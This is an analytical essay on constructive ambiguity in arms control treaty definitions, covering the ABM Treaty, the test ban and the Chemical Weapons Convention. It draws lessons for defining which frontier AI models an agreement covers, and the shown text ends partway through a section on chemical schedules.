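# Vague Terms in Arms Control Treaties and What They Imply for Frontier AI Agreements

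## Treaty definitions and the kinds of unclear wording

In arms control treaties, states promise to limit, scrap or never build certain weapons. Each treaty must describe the weapons it covers, but the wording is often unclear. Negotiators leave a central term undefined, or they write a definition that two governments can read differently. When they do this on purpose, so that parties who disagree can all accept the text, diplomats call it constructive ambiguity. Governments that want rules on advanced AI face the same problem in defining which systems the rules cover.

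### What a definition does

In an invented pact, two neighbouring states, Northland and Southland, promise to give up their rocket launchers. The definition of "rocket launcher" determines which machines the two armies must scrap. It also determines what inspectors may demand to see, since they have the right to look only for launchers. And if Southland parks a truck with four steel tubes near the border, Northland needs the definition to tell whether the truck breaches the pact.

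The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets rules for making, interpreting and ending treaties. Under Article 60, if one side seriously breaches a two-party treaty, the other may suspend or leave it.

A treaty's other clauses depend on its definition. In August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) urged states in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons not to weaken or narrow the paragraph that describes the weapon, which it called "the foundation for all subsequent provisions". A state that dislikes a prohibition can leave its wording unchanged and narrow the definition instead, so that the prohibition applies to very little.

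For *Evolution of Treaties*, a study for the Secure World Foundation, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other experts and examined ten treaties. In most cases, people had worked on technical definitions and ways to check compliance for years, sometimes decades, before formal talks began. Small groups then did most of the bargaining, and the chair often put together a final text that all sides might accept. Bennett chose the ten treaties partly for their ratifications and compliance records, so the findings describe relatively successful treaties.

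### Four kinds of unclear wording

People tend to call any unclear term "vague". It is worth being fussier than that, because different kinds of unclear wording need different repairs.

An ambiguous term has two or more distinct readings. Suppose the pact bans "mobile launchers". Northland takes this to mean launchers that drive under their own power, while Southland takes it to mean any launcher that a crew can move, including one on a trailer. Each reading is clear, but a trailer-mounted launcher is legal under the first and illegal under the second. More facts about the launcher will not settle the question, so someone has to choose a reading.

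A vague term has clear central cases and an unclear edge. Suppose the pact bans launchers "near the border". A launcher two kilometres away is near and one four hundred kilometres away is not, but at sixty kilometres nobody can say. The parties have to draw a line rather than choose between two readings, and any line will look a little arbitrary, such as fifty kilometres instead of fifty-five.

General terms, such as "any toxic chemical", are broad but clear. If the pact bans "any device that launches a rocket", the ban clearly covers the tube that holds a firework. The natural objection is that the ban covers too much, which an exception would fix.

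A treaty is silent when it uses a term without defining it or leaves a question without a rule. For example, it might ban launchers without defining "launcher", or define "launcher" carefully but have no rule on disassembled launchers in storage. Readers can fall back on the ordinary meaning of an undefined term, but a missing rule leaves them no wording to interpret. Each side will then probably do as it likes with its disassembled launchers until the other objects.

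Real treaty terms mix these kinds of unclear wording. The parties may agree that "mobile" covers anything a crew can move, then find that this reading is itself vague, because it doesn't settle whether a launcher counts if the crew needs a crane and two days to move it. A word can also be clear without being defined. Unclear wording doesn't prove that anyone made it unclear on purpose. Dörr and Schmalenbach's (2012) commentary, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, starts from the premise that no legal text drafted by people can rule out all doubt about its scope.

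### How states settle an unclear term

Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention set out the rules for interpreting treaties. The rules bind more or less every state, even the United States, which never ratified the convention, because they also apply as customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states. The UN General Assembly, in *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019), brought conclusions to this effect to the attention of all states.

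Under Article 31, an interpreter reads a treaty's terms in good faith, by their ordinary meaning, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. For the pact, this means asking what "mobile" normally means, how the drafters used the word in the annexes, and what the two states wanted from the deal. If the preamble names surprise attack as the danger, that supports Southland's reading, since an army can also launch a surprise attack using a trailer. The interpreter weighs these elements together, and none automatically takes priority. If the parties intended a term to have a special meaning, that meaning prevails, which is why a definition in the treaty itself is so important.

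Judges who apply these rules may give a term a more precise meaning than its drafters did. In 1999 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, had to locate a river border between Botswana and Namibia. An 1890 treaty placed it in the centre of the "main channel", and the judges assumed that the treaty's drafters had intended the term to have a precise meaning. A government that signs an ambiguous text hoping to keep its own reading therefore risks losing that reading if a dispute reaches a court. Arms control disputes seldom do, so the parties themselves resolve most of those that get resolved.

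They can do so by agreeing on a reading after they have concluded the treaty, or by applying it in a way that shows they agree. Article 31 requires an interpreter to take both into account. The conduct of only some of the parties counts for less, as a supplementary aid. A government that fails to react to another's practice may count as accepting it, but only where the circumstances called for a reaction. In the river case, as the International Law Commission recounts in its *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018), a joint commission of experts had reported on the disputed facts and one state did not respond. The court refused to treat that as agreement. (The Commission is the UN body of lawyers that drafts and codifies international law, and it wrote the conclusions that the General Assembly circulated.)

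Negotiating records rank lower. Under Article 32 an interpreter may use them to confirm a meaning already found, but may use them to determine the meaning only where the first method leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to an absurd result. Dörr and Schmalenbach attribute this low rank to a common suspicion that such records are incomplete and misleading. Bennett's account of the bargaining makes the suspicion plausible, since delegates who strike a deal in a small group late at night may leave little on paper. The records are also of limited help with constructive ambiguity, because if the delegates never agreed on a meaning, even a complete and accurate record will show only that they did not agree.

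A state can also interpret a term on its own. If thirty more states wanted to join the pact, one might announce on signing that it understands "mobile" to include trailers. This is an interpretive statement, which records what the text is understood to mean without changing it. A chair can make one too. If the other parties accept the statement as an instrument related to the treaty, it becomes part of the context in which everyone must read the term. Otherwise, it is evidence of what one government thought.

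Another state announces that it will not apply the ban to launchers on its islands. This is a reservation, a statement by which a state tries to exclude or change the legal effect of a provision for itself. It is still a reservation if the state calls it an interpretation. A party that accepts the reservation gets the same relief in its dealings with the reserving state. States may make reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they conflict with its object and purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Ottawa and Oslo treaties all forbid reservations to their articles, so a government that cannot accept a term in one of them must record an interpretive statement or stay out.

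Finally, the parties can settle a term when they meet to review the treaty. The International Law Commission gives an example from the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, whose parties promise not to develop or keep biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The promise does not mention who or what the agents might harm. At their 1991 review conference, the parties specified, without amending the treaty, that the promise covers agents harmful to plants and animals as well as humans.

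The Basel Convention, which governs shipments of hazardous waste, is a messier case. Its amendments take effect after acceptance by "at least three-fourths of the Parties who accepted them". This confusing phrase could mean three-quarters of the states that were parties when the meeting adopted the amendment, or three-quarters of the parties at the time of each new acceptance, a number that grows as states join. The UN's lawyers favoured the second reading. In 2011 the parties chose the first by consensus, after debating whether they needed a formal amendment to do so. Japan went along, but put on record that it accepted the reading "only in this particular instance".

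### The consensus rule

Japan's position shows the limits of a decision by consensus. Consensus means that a body decides without a vote and without formal objection, so any single state can block a decision by objecting. States that stay silent do not necessarily agree on the substance, and the International Law Commission holds that adoption by consensus is not enough to prove a shared interpretation.

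Treaty law does not require negotiators to work by consensus. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, an international conference adopts a treaty text by a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The Biological Weapons Convention's first review conference allowed voting only after all efforts at consensus had failed. In the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), consensus is more a tradition than a written requirement. Delegates adopted that convention in 1980 without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote.

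Consensus shapes wording in two ways. First, every clause stays open until the end. In its working draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025), the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS) proceeded on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A state that accepts a definition can therefore reopen it later, when it sees the prohibitions attached. Second, the last state to object has great power over individual words. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the CCW's review conference in November 2026. Most states wanted a mandate to "negotiate" a treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia would not accept the verb, and at about 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" became "elaborate". Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for such a treaty, but other reports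 of the result agree. An Associated Press dispatch carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), has the same verb and adds that consensus tends to produce a low common denominator.

### The four negotiations

Negotiators drafted the Chemical Weapons Convention in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva that works by consensus. They finished the text in 1992, after more than a decade of talks, and states began signing it in Paris in January 1993. It entered into force in 1997, with an inspectorate in The Hague to check compliance.

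The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines. Canada launched the process in October 1996, outside the established UN forums, after talks in the CCW had restricted mines but not banned them. Willing states adopted the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and signed it in Ottawa that December.

The Oslo treaty of 2008, whose formal name is the Convention on Cluster Munitions, bans most weapons that scatter smaller bomblets over an area. Norway started this process in February 2007 on the Ottawa model, again with states that wanted a ban and again with voting allowed. The states adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008 and signed it in Oslo in December. (So the Ottawa treaty's text comes from Oslo and the Oslo treaty's from Dublin, which has confused better-informed people than the present reader.)

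The CCW is a framework treaty with 128 parties and five protocols on particular weapons. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and in a group of governmental experts since 2017. In September 2026 they agreed on a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as "defining" the weapons, although the states preferred the word "characterization". In November the parties gave the expert group until 2028 to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

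### Frontier models and covered models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, and a covered model is an AI model to which a given rule applies. A rule for frontier models has to specify which models it covers because "frontier" is a vague term, and a model at the frontier when governments sign an agreement may be ordinary two years later. Suppose that states promise to let outside inspectors test every frontier model before release. A company with a model ready to ship needs to know whether the promise applies to it, and the other governments need to know whether releasing it untested would be a breach. Bennett lists technology with both civilian and military uses, and high technical complexity, among the areas where arms control has had mixed success. AI has both features. Drafters of AI rules have mostly looked for a substitute that someone can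 measure or test. They may set a compute threshold, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which the rule applies, or a capability threshold, which is a level of measured or judged ability that triggers the rule.

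## Why negotiators choose unclear words

Negotiators often leave a term vague even when they could have agreed on a precise meaning. Defenders of this practice usually argue that settling every case in advance takes too much work, that nobody can foresee which cases will matter, that leaders have to win support for one text from audiences that want different things, and that the dispute a clear term would have prevented may never arise. All four arguments are plausible, but critics have a reply to each.

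### The price of precision

Firms face the same choice when they write contracts. *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) divides the cost of a contract into a front end, where the parties think through the cases and draft, and a back end, where somebody enforces what they drafted. A seller can promise a widget that weighs ten pounds or one of merchantable quality. The parties must work out beforehand that weight matters if they want to promise it, but a court then has little to decide. "Merchantable" is quick to write, but the court must work out which evidence counts. The parties pay that later cost only for the case that arises, and often avoid it by settling. Firms therefore still promise "best efforts", although many contract theorists think they shouldn't.

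The argument carries over to treaties with one large gap, which is that states often lack the judge that Scott and Triantis's parties have. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of the agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security that states had registered with the United Nations. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her 2016 book, she reports that about half of the sampled agreements contain no provision for settling disputes. If nobody has the authority to decide what "merchantable" means, the back end is another negotiation, probably a more hostile one.

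On the other hand, negotiation is also harder for treaties. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models cooperation in two phases. States first bargain over which deal to adopt, then enforce it by threatening to stop cooperating with anyone who cheats. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, the threat works better, since a cheat has more to lose. But they also bargain harder, because a favourable clause will benefit them for decades. A 2014 research note, *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, tested this on a random sample of agreements from different fields. Those without an end date had taken twice as long to negotiate, though hard subjects might produce both long talks and permanent treaties, so the end date may not explain the whole gap. An unclear term should also speed up talks, because a state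 can accept the wording without yet conceding the point. The study didn't test clarity, so this is an inference from Fearon's logic.

### An uncertain future

Treaty drafters have a second reason to leave terms open, because they know less about the future than sellers of ordinary goods do. Koremenos counts imprecise wording among the tools that make an agreement flexible, along with end dates, escape clauses, withdrawal clauses and reservations. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, with colleagues, had described how legal an arrangement is by its precision, its binding force and the power it gives third parties to interpret it. In 2000, the two argued that states often choose "soft law", which is weak on at least one of these scales, because it takes less work to negotiate, gives up less sovereignty and makes compromise easier.

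But uncertainty is a reason to make a treaty flexible, and a treaty can be flexible without being vague. Northland and Southland, the two states in the invented rocket-launcher pact, could define "mobile" exactly and let the definition lapse after five years. Until then, both armies would know what they may keep. The typical agreement in Koremenos's sample has an end date, as do more than 80 per cent of the economic agreements. Koremenos (2005) found in an earlier paper, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, that states use end dates more when uncertainty is greater.

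End dates can also make agreements less durable. *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (2013), Amy Nelson's doctoral dissertation, examined 43 successful and failed arms control negotiations from 1945 to 2010 (the chapter summary gives 42). They included two-party and multi-party talks on nuclear and conventional weapons. Nelson coded each for features linked to risk and uncertainty, and added case studies. The dissertation found that modest goals made agreements quicker to reach but less durable. The agreements that lasted tended to cover more ground and include confidence-building measures, such as information exchanges and inspections. The limited scope and duration that made a deal possible in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union also helped explain why the deal did not last.

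Nelson's main findings concern the breadth of agreements and do not show whether unclear terms help or hurt. But they suggest that what the parties can learn about each other after signing matters a good deal, and an open term gives them more to argue about if they learn little.

### One text, several audiences

The third premise is that when two equally strong sides reach a stalemate, an ambiguous text lets both claim victory to their own governments and voters. One example in *Agreeing to Disagree* (Byers, 2004) is the convention against hostage-taking, which states began drafting after Israeli commandos freed hostages at Entebbe airport in Uganda in 1976. Developed countries wanted room to protect their nationals, while developing countries feared that "rescue" would become a pretext for invasion. The 1979 convention neither grants nor denies a right to rescue hostages by force on another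 state's territory.

Security Council Resolution 242, adopted after the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, differs between its English and French texts. The English text calls for Israeli withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", which may mean some of them. The French text has "des territoires occupés", which reads more naturally as all of them. Some delegates would accept the resolution only in English and others only in French.

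Unclear words let each government describe a treaty differently to its own public, but people in each country can also learn what the other government said. In April 2010 the United States and Russia signed New START, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Its preamble recognised an "interrelationship" between offensive and defensive arms. Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, told Americans that the treaty did not restrict missile defence. Sergei Lavrov, her Russian counterpart, called the link to missile defence legally binding. In *The "New START" Treaty*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Groves (2010) argued that the two governments had not agreed on the same terms and that the Senate therefore had nothing to consent to.

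The Senate consented anyway that December, after recording its own understanding that the treaty put almost no limits on missile defence. Russia never used missile defence as its reason to leave, and the treaty lasted until 2026. Groves was right about the two readings but wrong to treat them as fatal. Missile defence mattered to both governments, but the treaty's limits on launchers and warheads did not depend on the disputed sentence. An equally ambiguous definition of "warhead" would have been much more serious.

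### Disputes that come back

New START also illustrates the fourth premise, that the dispute may never arise, but such disputes do arise fairly often. In November 2002, after eight weeks of negotiation, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 on Iraq's weapons. The resolution declared Iraq in "material breach" of earlier resolutions and warned of "serious consequences", but it did not contain "all necessary means", the phrase the Council normally uses to authorise force. It also required the Council to meet and consider any new breach, without specifying whether war needed a new decision. Four months later the United States and Britain invaded, claiming authority from the resolution. France and Russia denied that it gave any.

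Byers thinks the Council members knew the text would support both arguments. The opponents of war gained several months and a new round of weapons inspections. They also reasoned that if Washington was going to invade anyway, an arguable authorisation would do less harm to the general rules on force than an open claim that states may attack to forestall distant threats. In this view, the ambiguity served its purpose even though the war came. But it also made Council members more cautious, and they worded their next resolutions on Iraq very tightly.

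A Security Council resolution differs from a treaty, and the drafters of 1441 were trying to postpone a crisis already under way, so the Minsk agreement on eastern Ukraine is perhaps a better comparison. Mikhail Troitskiy, writing in YaleGlobal in 2018, listed it with New START as a case in which ambiguity had been constructive because both sides had consented to it. Russia and Ukraine disagreed about whether elections in the separatist areas or Ukrainian control of the border should come first. They never resolved this, and in 2022 Russia launched its full invasion. The war had larger causes than this dispute, but an ambiguity can still do harm when both sides have consented to it.

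### Whose reading wins

When a dispute returns and no judge is available, the outcome may depend on which side is stronger. Herbert Kelman, a psychologist who studied conflict, complained that the ambiguities that made the 1993 Oslo accord between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization possible also favoured Israel, which was better placed to resolve them its own way. Pehar's *Diplomatic Ambiguity* (2005) traces similar worries back to François de Callières, an eighteenth-century writer on negotiation, who warned that a ruler who wanted to restart a war could find a pretext in an obscure clause.

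Pehar's main case is the failed talks on Kosovo at Rambouillet in early 1999. The Kosovo Albanian delegation wanted a referendum on independence, and the Serbian delegation wanted Kosovo to remain in Yugoslavia. The mediators proposed that after three years an international meeting would work towards a final settlement "on the basis of the will of the people", among other things. The Albanians asked for the word "referendum" but did not get it. The Americans then privately assured them that the phrase meant a referendum. The Serbs understood the ambiguity, and one mediator advised them to record their reading in a side letter. But the draft also gave the head of an international mission the final word on interpreting its civilian parts, and the Serbs expected that person to side against them. They refused to sign, and NATO began bombing on 24 March.

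Pehar accuses the American diplomats of using the ambiguity to bring on a war that would be blamed on the Serbs, which is a contested reading of their motives. His general view is milder. He denies that ambiguity always serves the stronger side, and notes that some historians think Israel used Resolution 242 to mislead the United States. He also argues that exploiting an ambiguity depends on the victim missing the second meaning. That is a good reply to theories of deception, but it doesn't answer Kelman, since a weaker party may see both meanings, sign for lack of a better offer, and then watch the stronger party act on its own reading.

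### A rule for leaving a term open

As a rough rule, these arguments favor leaving a term open when the loss from settling it now would exceed the chance of a later dispute multiplied by the loss that dispute would cause.

In this invented example, Northland and Southland disagree about whether "mobile" launchers include launchers on trailers. Agreeing on a definition would take six more months and cost the two states a total of 10 million crowns. If they leave the term undefined, they estimate a 20 per cent chance of a later dispute, which would cost them 30 million crowns, mostly for extra border patrols. The expected cost of a dispute is therefore 6 million crowns, so they should leave the term undefined. If the chance of a dispute were 50 per cent, the expected cost would be 15 million and they should define the term. The two options cost the same when the chance is one in three.

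Now suppose that pressing for an answer has a one-in-four chance of wrecking the talks, and that the pact is worth 100 million crowns. The expected cost of settling the term rises from 10 million to 35 million, which is more than the full loss from a dispute. Negotiators should then leave the term open even if a dispute is certain. This is the strongest argument for constructive ambiguity. Byers describes roughly this choice at the Security Council, between an ambiguous resolution and none.

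The rule also shows how the stronger side gains from a vague term. In the earlier case with no danger of collapse and a 50 per cent chance of a dispute, each side would pay 5 million if they split the 10 million cost of settling the term's meaning equally. Northland has the larger army and expects its reading to prevail, so a dispute would cost it 5 million and Southland 25 million. Northland's expected loss from leaving the term open is therefore 2.5 million, so it prefers not to settle. Southland's is 12.5 million, so it wants to settle. Settling would cost the two sides less in total, but Northland has no reason to agree unless Southland offers something in return.

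Two of the inputs, the chance and the loss, are hard to estimate. Nelson's *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* (2018) distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Negotiators mostly face uncertainty, and intelligence estimates can make it look misleadingly precise. It is therefore safer to calculate the break-even chance, such as the one in three above, and judge whether the real chance is clearly higher or lower. The chance also depends on the wording, because a government that dislikes a limit will look for an ambiguous term in it. The loss is easy to underestimate because people who expect to win an argument don't plan for losing it. Byers suspects that most Council members sincerely thought their own reading of Resolution 1441 was correct.

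### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting defences against long-range missiles. Each country could protect two sites, a limit they cut to one in 1974. The reasoning was that a country with strong defences might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get past them. Nelson reports that the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin regarded the treaty as the best model of arms control.

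The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty defined an anti-ballistic missile system as a system to counter strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms. An agreed statement attached to the treaty said that if anyone created systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, the parties would discuss specific limits on them.

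For thirteen years the US government treated Article V of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a ban on developing and testing space-based lasers. In October 1985 Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, announced on television that the treaty allowed both. Two years earlier Reagan had launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to build a missile shield, and parts of it would have had to work in space.

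Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, proposed the new reading. He argued that "currently consisting of" limited the definition to the technology of 1972, so Article V did not cover lasers and the agreed statement restricted only their deployment. Defenders of the old reading replied that "currently" introduced a list of examples. They argued that a laser that shot down missiles was a system to counter missiles, so Article V applied to it if it was mobile or in space. They read the agreed statement as being about fixed, land-based lasers, the only kind Article V did not cover.

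"Currently consisting of" is an ambiguous phrase, but the old reading was better under ordinary principles of interpretation. Sofaer's reading made the space ban nearly useless as technology advanced, which is an odd purpose for a treaty of unlimited duration. He relied heavily on the secret negotiating record, which he thought showed that the Soviets had never accepted a ban on testing future systems. Soviet negotiators had indeed been reluctant to limit devices that nobody could yet describe. But the record was open to interpretation. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, rejected the new reading, while Paul Nitze, who had served under him, accepted it.

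Within days of McFarlane's announcement, the administration called the broad reading legally justified but promised to follow the narrow one for the time being. Moscow and several American allies objected to the broad reading, but Congress did the most to stop it. In 1987 Senator Sam Nunn published his own study of the record and concluded that the Senate had approved the ABM Treaty on the narrow reading. Congress then refused to fund tests that would violate the narrow reading. When the Senate approved a treaty on medium-range missiles in 1988, it added a condition that the United States would interpret that treaty as the president and the Senate had both understood it at the time of approval. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty in 1993, and the treaty remained in force until President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002.

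The case complicates the claim that the stronger party's reading prevails. The executive branch of a superpower adopted the reading that suited it and lost to its own legislature, because the public record from 1972 showed that officials had told senators what the words meant. Had the negotiators kept their explanation vague at home as well, Nunn would have had far less evidence against the executive branch's reading.

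### The test ban and zero yield

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define a nuclear explosion. Most cases are clear, but weapons laboratories also run experiments in which a little nuclear material releases a little energy, and these are harder to classify. In a subcritical experiment, conventional explosives squeeze plutonium without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. A hydronuclear experiment starts such a reaction but stops it at a yield that may equal only a few grams or kilograms of conventional explosive.

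At first each nuclear power wanted an exemption that suited its own laboratories. The United States favoured a yield limit of about two kilograms, Russia about ten tonnes, and France a hundred tonnes or more. No number would have satisfied all of them, let alone the states without nuclear weapons. In August 1995 France and then the United States backed a ban on any yield, and the other nuclear powers followed over the next year. The resulting rule, known as zero yield, bans every experiment that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction and permits subcritical ones.

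The nuclear powers recorded the zero-yield standard in public statements, not in the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A technical definition of a nuclear explosion would have needed exceptions for reactors and laser fusion experiments, and negotiators could have disputed each one. It would also have pushed governments to discuss weapon physics with states that were not supposed to learn it. Even without a definition, the Conference on Disarmament could not agree on the treaty, because India objected. *30 years later* (2026), published by the physicians' campaign group IPPNW, recounts that the talks ended without unanimity on 9 August 1996 and that the UN General Assembly adopted the text by vote a month later.

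In October 1999 the Senate rejected the test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48. One of its critics' several objections was that, because the treaty didn't define "explosion", Russia might interpret the word more loosely and continue small tests. In 2020 the State Department alleged that Russia had conducted experiments with a nuclear yield and raised concerns about China. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reported for the Associated Press that President Trump had accused both countries of testing and that both denied it. The United States and Russia had also threatened to resume tests. According to Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, the United States has since set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to detect decoupled tests, in which a large underground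 cavity muffles the seismic signal. It suspects China of conducting such tests.

This dispute is about what happened underground, not about the missing definition of "nuclear explosion." Russia and China deny that they have tested. Either could have defended small explosions as lawful, but neither has done so in public. Even a perfect definition would not reveal whether they tested. On-site inspections might, but they can begin only when the treaty enters into force. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), counts 179 ratifications, but the treaty still requires ratification by several states, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its own in 2023. By the cost rule, leaving the term undefined looks like a reasonable bargain, since insisting on a definition might have made the talks fail, but the bargain depended on the public statements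 that narrowed the term.

### "Disciplined ambiguity"

In 2026, Nelson and Michael O'Hanlon proposed a different use for ambiguity in Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age*. New START had ended, and China's arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600. They argue that equal limits would not be stable among three powers, because the United States cannot accept limits that let Russia and China each match it, and Russia and China will not accept a combined total below the American one.

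Nelson and O'Hanlon propose "disciplined ambiguity", which would replace binding ceilings with political benchmarks that discourage large build-ups. Governments would exchange data and declare their plans, and monitors would check whether forces roughly matched the declarations, without verifying exact numbers. The aim is to disclose enough to prevent worst-case planning without revealing operational details.

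Unlike constructive ambiguity, which is about wording, the ambiguity here is mainly about weapons. A state could declare its forces only roughly even if every term in the text were clear. In practice the two would mix, because a benchmark against "major" expansion is itself vague. If China added 150 warheads, its rivals would have to decide whether that was major using deliberately approximate figures. Nelson and O'Hanlon also want a renewed political commitment not to resume nuclear explosive testing. Unless its drafters specified zero yield, that commitment would rely on the same undefined term as the test ban.

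## The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition by purpose

Unlike the test ban, which leaves "nuclear explosion" undefined, the Chemical Weapons Convention defines its central term. It defines a chemical weapon by what its owner intends to do with it, without naming any chemicals, because many of the poisons an army might want are also useful to dye works, hospitals or waterworks. Officials would struggle to apply that rule on its own, so the drafters added lists of chemicals and an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

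### Article II, step by step

Article II(1) of the Convention classifies toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception holds only if "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This rule is called the general purpose criterion.

To apply the definition, an official first asks whether the substance is a toxic chemical. This term is general rather than vague, and covers any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, regardless of its origin or how it is made. Sarin and chlorine qualify, as do many household cleaning products.

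The Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine. It also permits their use for protection, such as testing gas masks, and for military purposes that do not depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel. The last permitted purpose is law enforcement, including riot control, and governments still dispute the limits of this exception.

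The type and quantity of a chemical must also fit the purpose. A dye factory, for example, does not need sarin. Five kilograms of nerve agent might fit a programme for testing gas masks, but five hundred tonnes would not, whatever the government said about its plans. The condition is vague because nobody can name the exact quantity at which a stock becomes too large for testing masks.

Article II(1) also covers munitions and devices "specifically designed" to harm people through the toxicity of such chemicals. The definition applies to all these items "together or separately", so an empty gas shell is a chemical weapon, and so is a drum of sarin without a shell.

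### From "other gases" to a purpose test

Diplomats faced the problem of dual use, where the same substance has civilian and military uses, at a 1925 conference in Geneva on the arms trade. The American delegate Theodore Burton proposed a ban on exporting gases intended for war, and the delegates then had to say which gases those were. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) recounts expert evidence that industry used all the materials of chemical warfare every day. One French professor saw very little difference between making medicines and making war gases.

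An export ban would also have been unfair, because states with a chemical industry could have gone on arming themselves while the others went without. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) describes how the delegates gave up on restricting trade and instead banned the use of the gases in war. This let them avoid the question of dual use, because there is little doubt about the purpose of a gas used in war.

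The Geneva Protocol of June 1925 had a different flaw, an ambiguous term with one reading in each language. Its English text bans "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", but the French has "similaires" (similar) in place of "other". Tear gas is certainly another gas, but whether it is similar to a poisonous one is debatable. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide to the negotiations written while they were under way, reports that Britain raised the problem in 1930. It became serious when the United States used tear gas and herbicides on a large scale in Vietnam. In 1969 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution with a definition broad enough to cover both. The United States and two other states voted against it and many abstained, so it could not settle the meaning for all the protocol's parties.

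The purpose test, or general purpose criterion, came from a separate effort in the 1930s to ban peacetime preparations for chemical war, when chemicals are not yet being used in ways that reveal their purpose. In May 1932 the disarmament conference of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, gave the question to a committee of fourteen states. The Trench (2015), Zanders's research site, traces the foundations of the criterion to the committee's report. The conference's draft treaty contained the first full version, but the conference collapsed and the draft was never adopted.

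The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 revived the idea with its own test of types and quantities, but it had no list of agents and no inspectorate. Bernauer explains that Western governments in particular would not accept such a simple treaty for chemical weapons. Armies thought germs were too unpredictable for the battlefield, but they had used gas repeatedly and might want to use it again.

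### How the list lost and came back

In the 1970s negotiators in Geneva argued over whether to ban all chemical weapons at once or start with the most lethal. Several Western governments preferred the second course because they doubted that anyone could check a ban on chemicals that industry made in huge quantities. Japan's proposal came closest to a closed list. Its treaty would aim at a complete ban but at first cover only some chemicals. Negotiators would either list the chemicals that were temporarily exempt and shorten that list over time, or list those that no state could exempt and lengthen it. Japan pointed to the 1961 convention on narcotic drugs, which works by listing substances. By August 1976 there were four draft treaties, including separate drafts of a comprehensive ban by the Soviet bloc, the non-aligned states and Britain.

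Critics of a partial ban feared that armies would move their efforts to whatever it left out, and that the complete ban would never follow. A list also needed constant updating and could never be complete.

Some delegations proposed a limit on toxicity instead, but this would have missed binary weapons, which hold two chemicals that may both be fairly harmless until they mix in flight to form a nerve agent. It would also have missed milder poisons that can still be effective against people without masks. West Germany suggested scoring each chemical on toxicity, shelf life, volatility and other military qualities, which would have been laborious. A purpose test covered all these cases and allowed the small amounts that laboratories need for medical and protective research.

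The debate ended with a definition based on purpose and a separate role for lists of chemicals. In August 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union told the other delegations that they had agreed on a comprehensive ban based on purpose, with toxicity as a supplementary test. During the 1980s negotiators brought lists back to decide which chemicals governments would have to report and inspectors would have to watch. According to a bracketed note in the final Article II, the lists, called schedules, identify chemicals "for the application of verification measures", so a chemical that is on no schedule can still be a weapon.

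### Schedules, declarations and inspectors

According to *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC), the drafters sorted chemicals into three schedules by their toxicity, history as weapons and commercial value. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A state may hold at most one tonne of these in total, for research, medicine or protection. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene.

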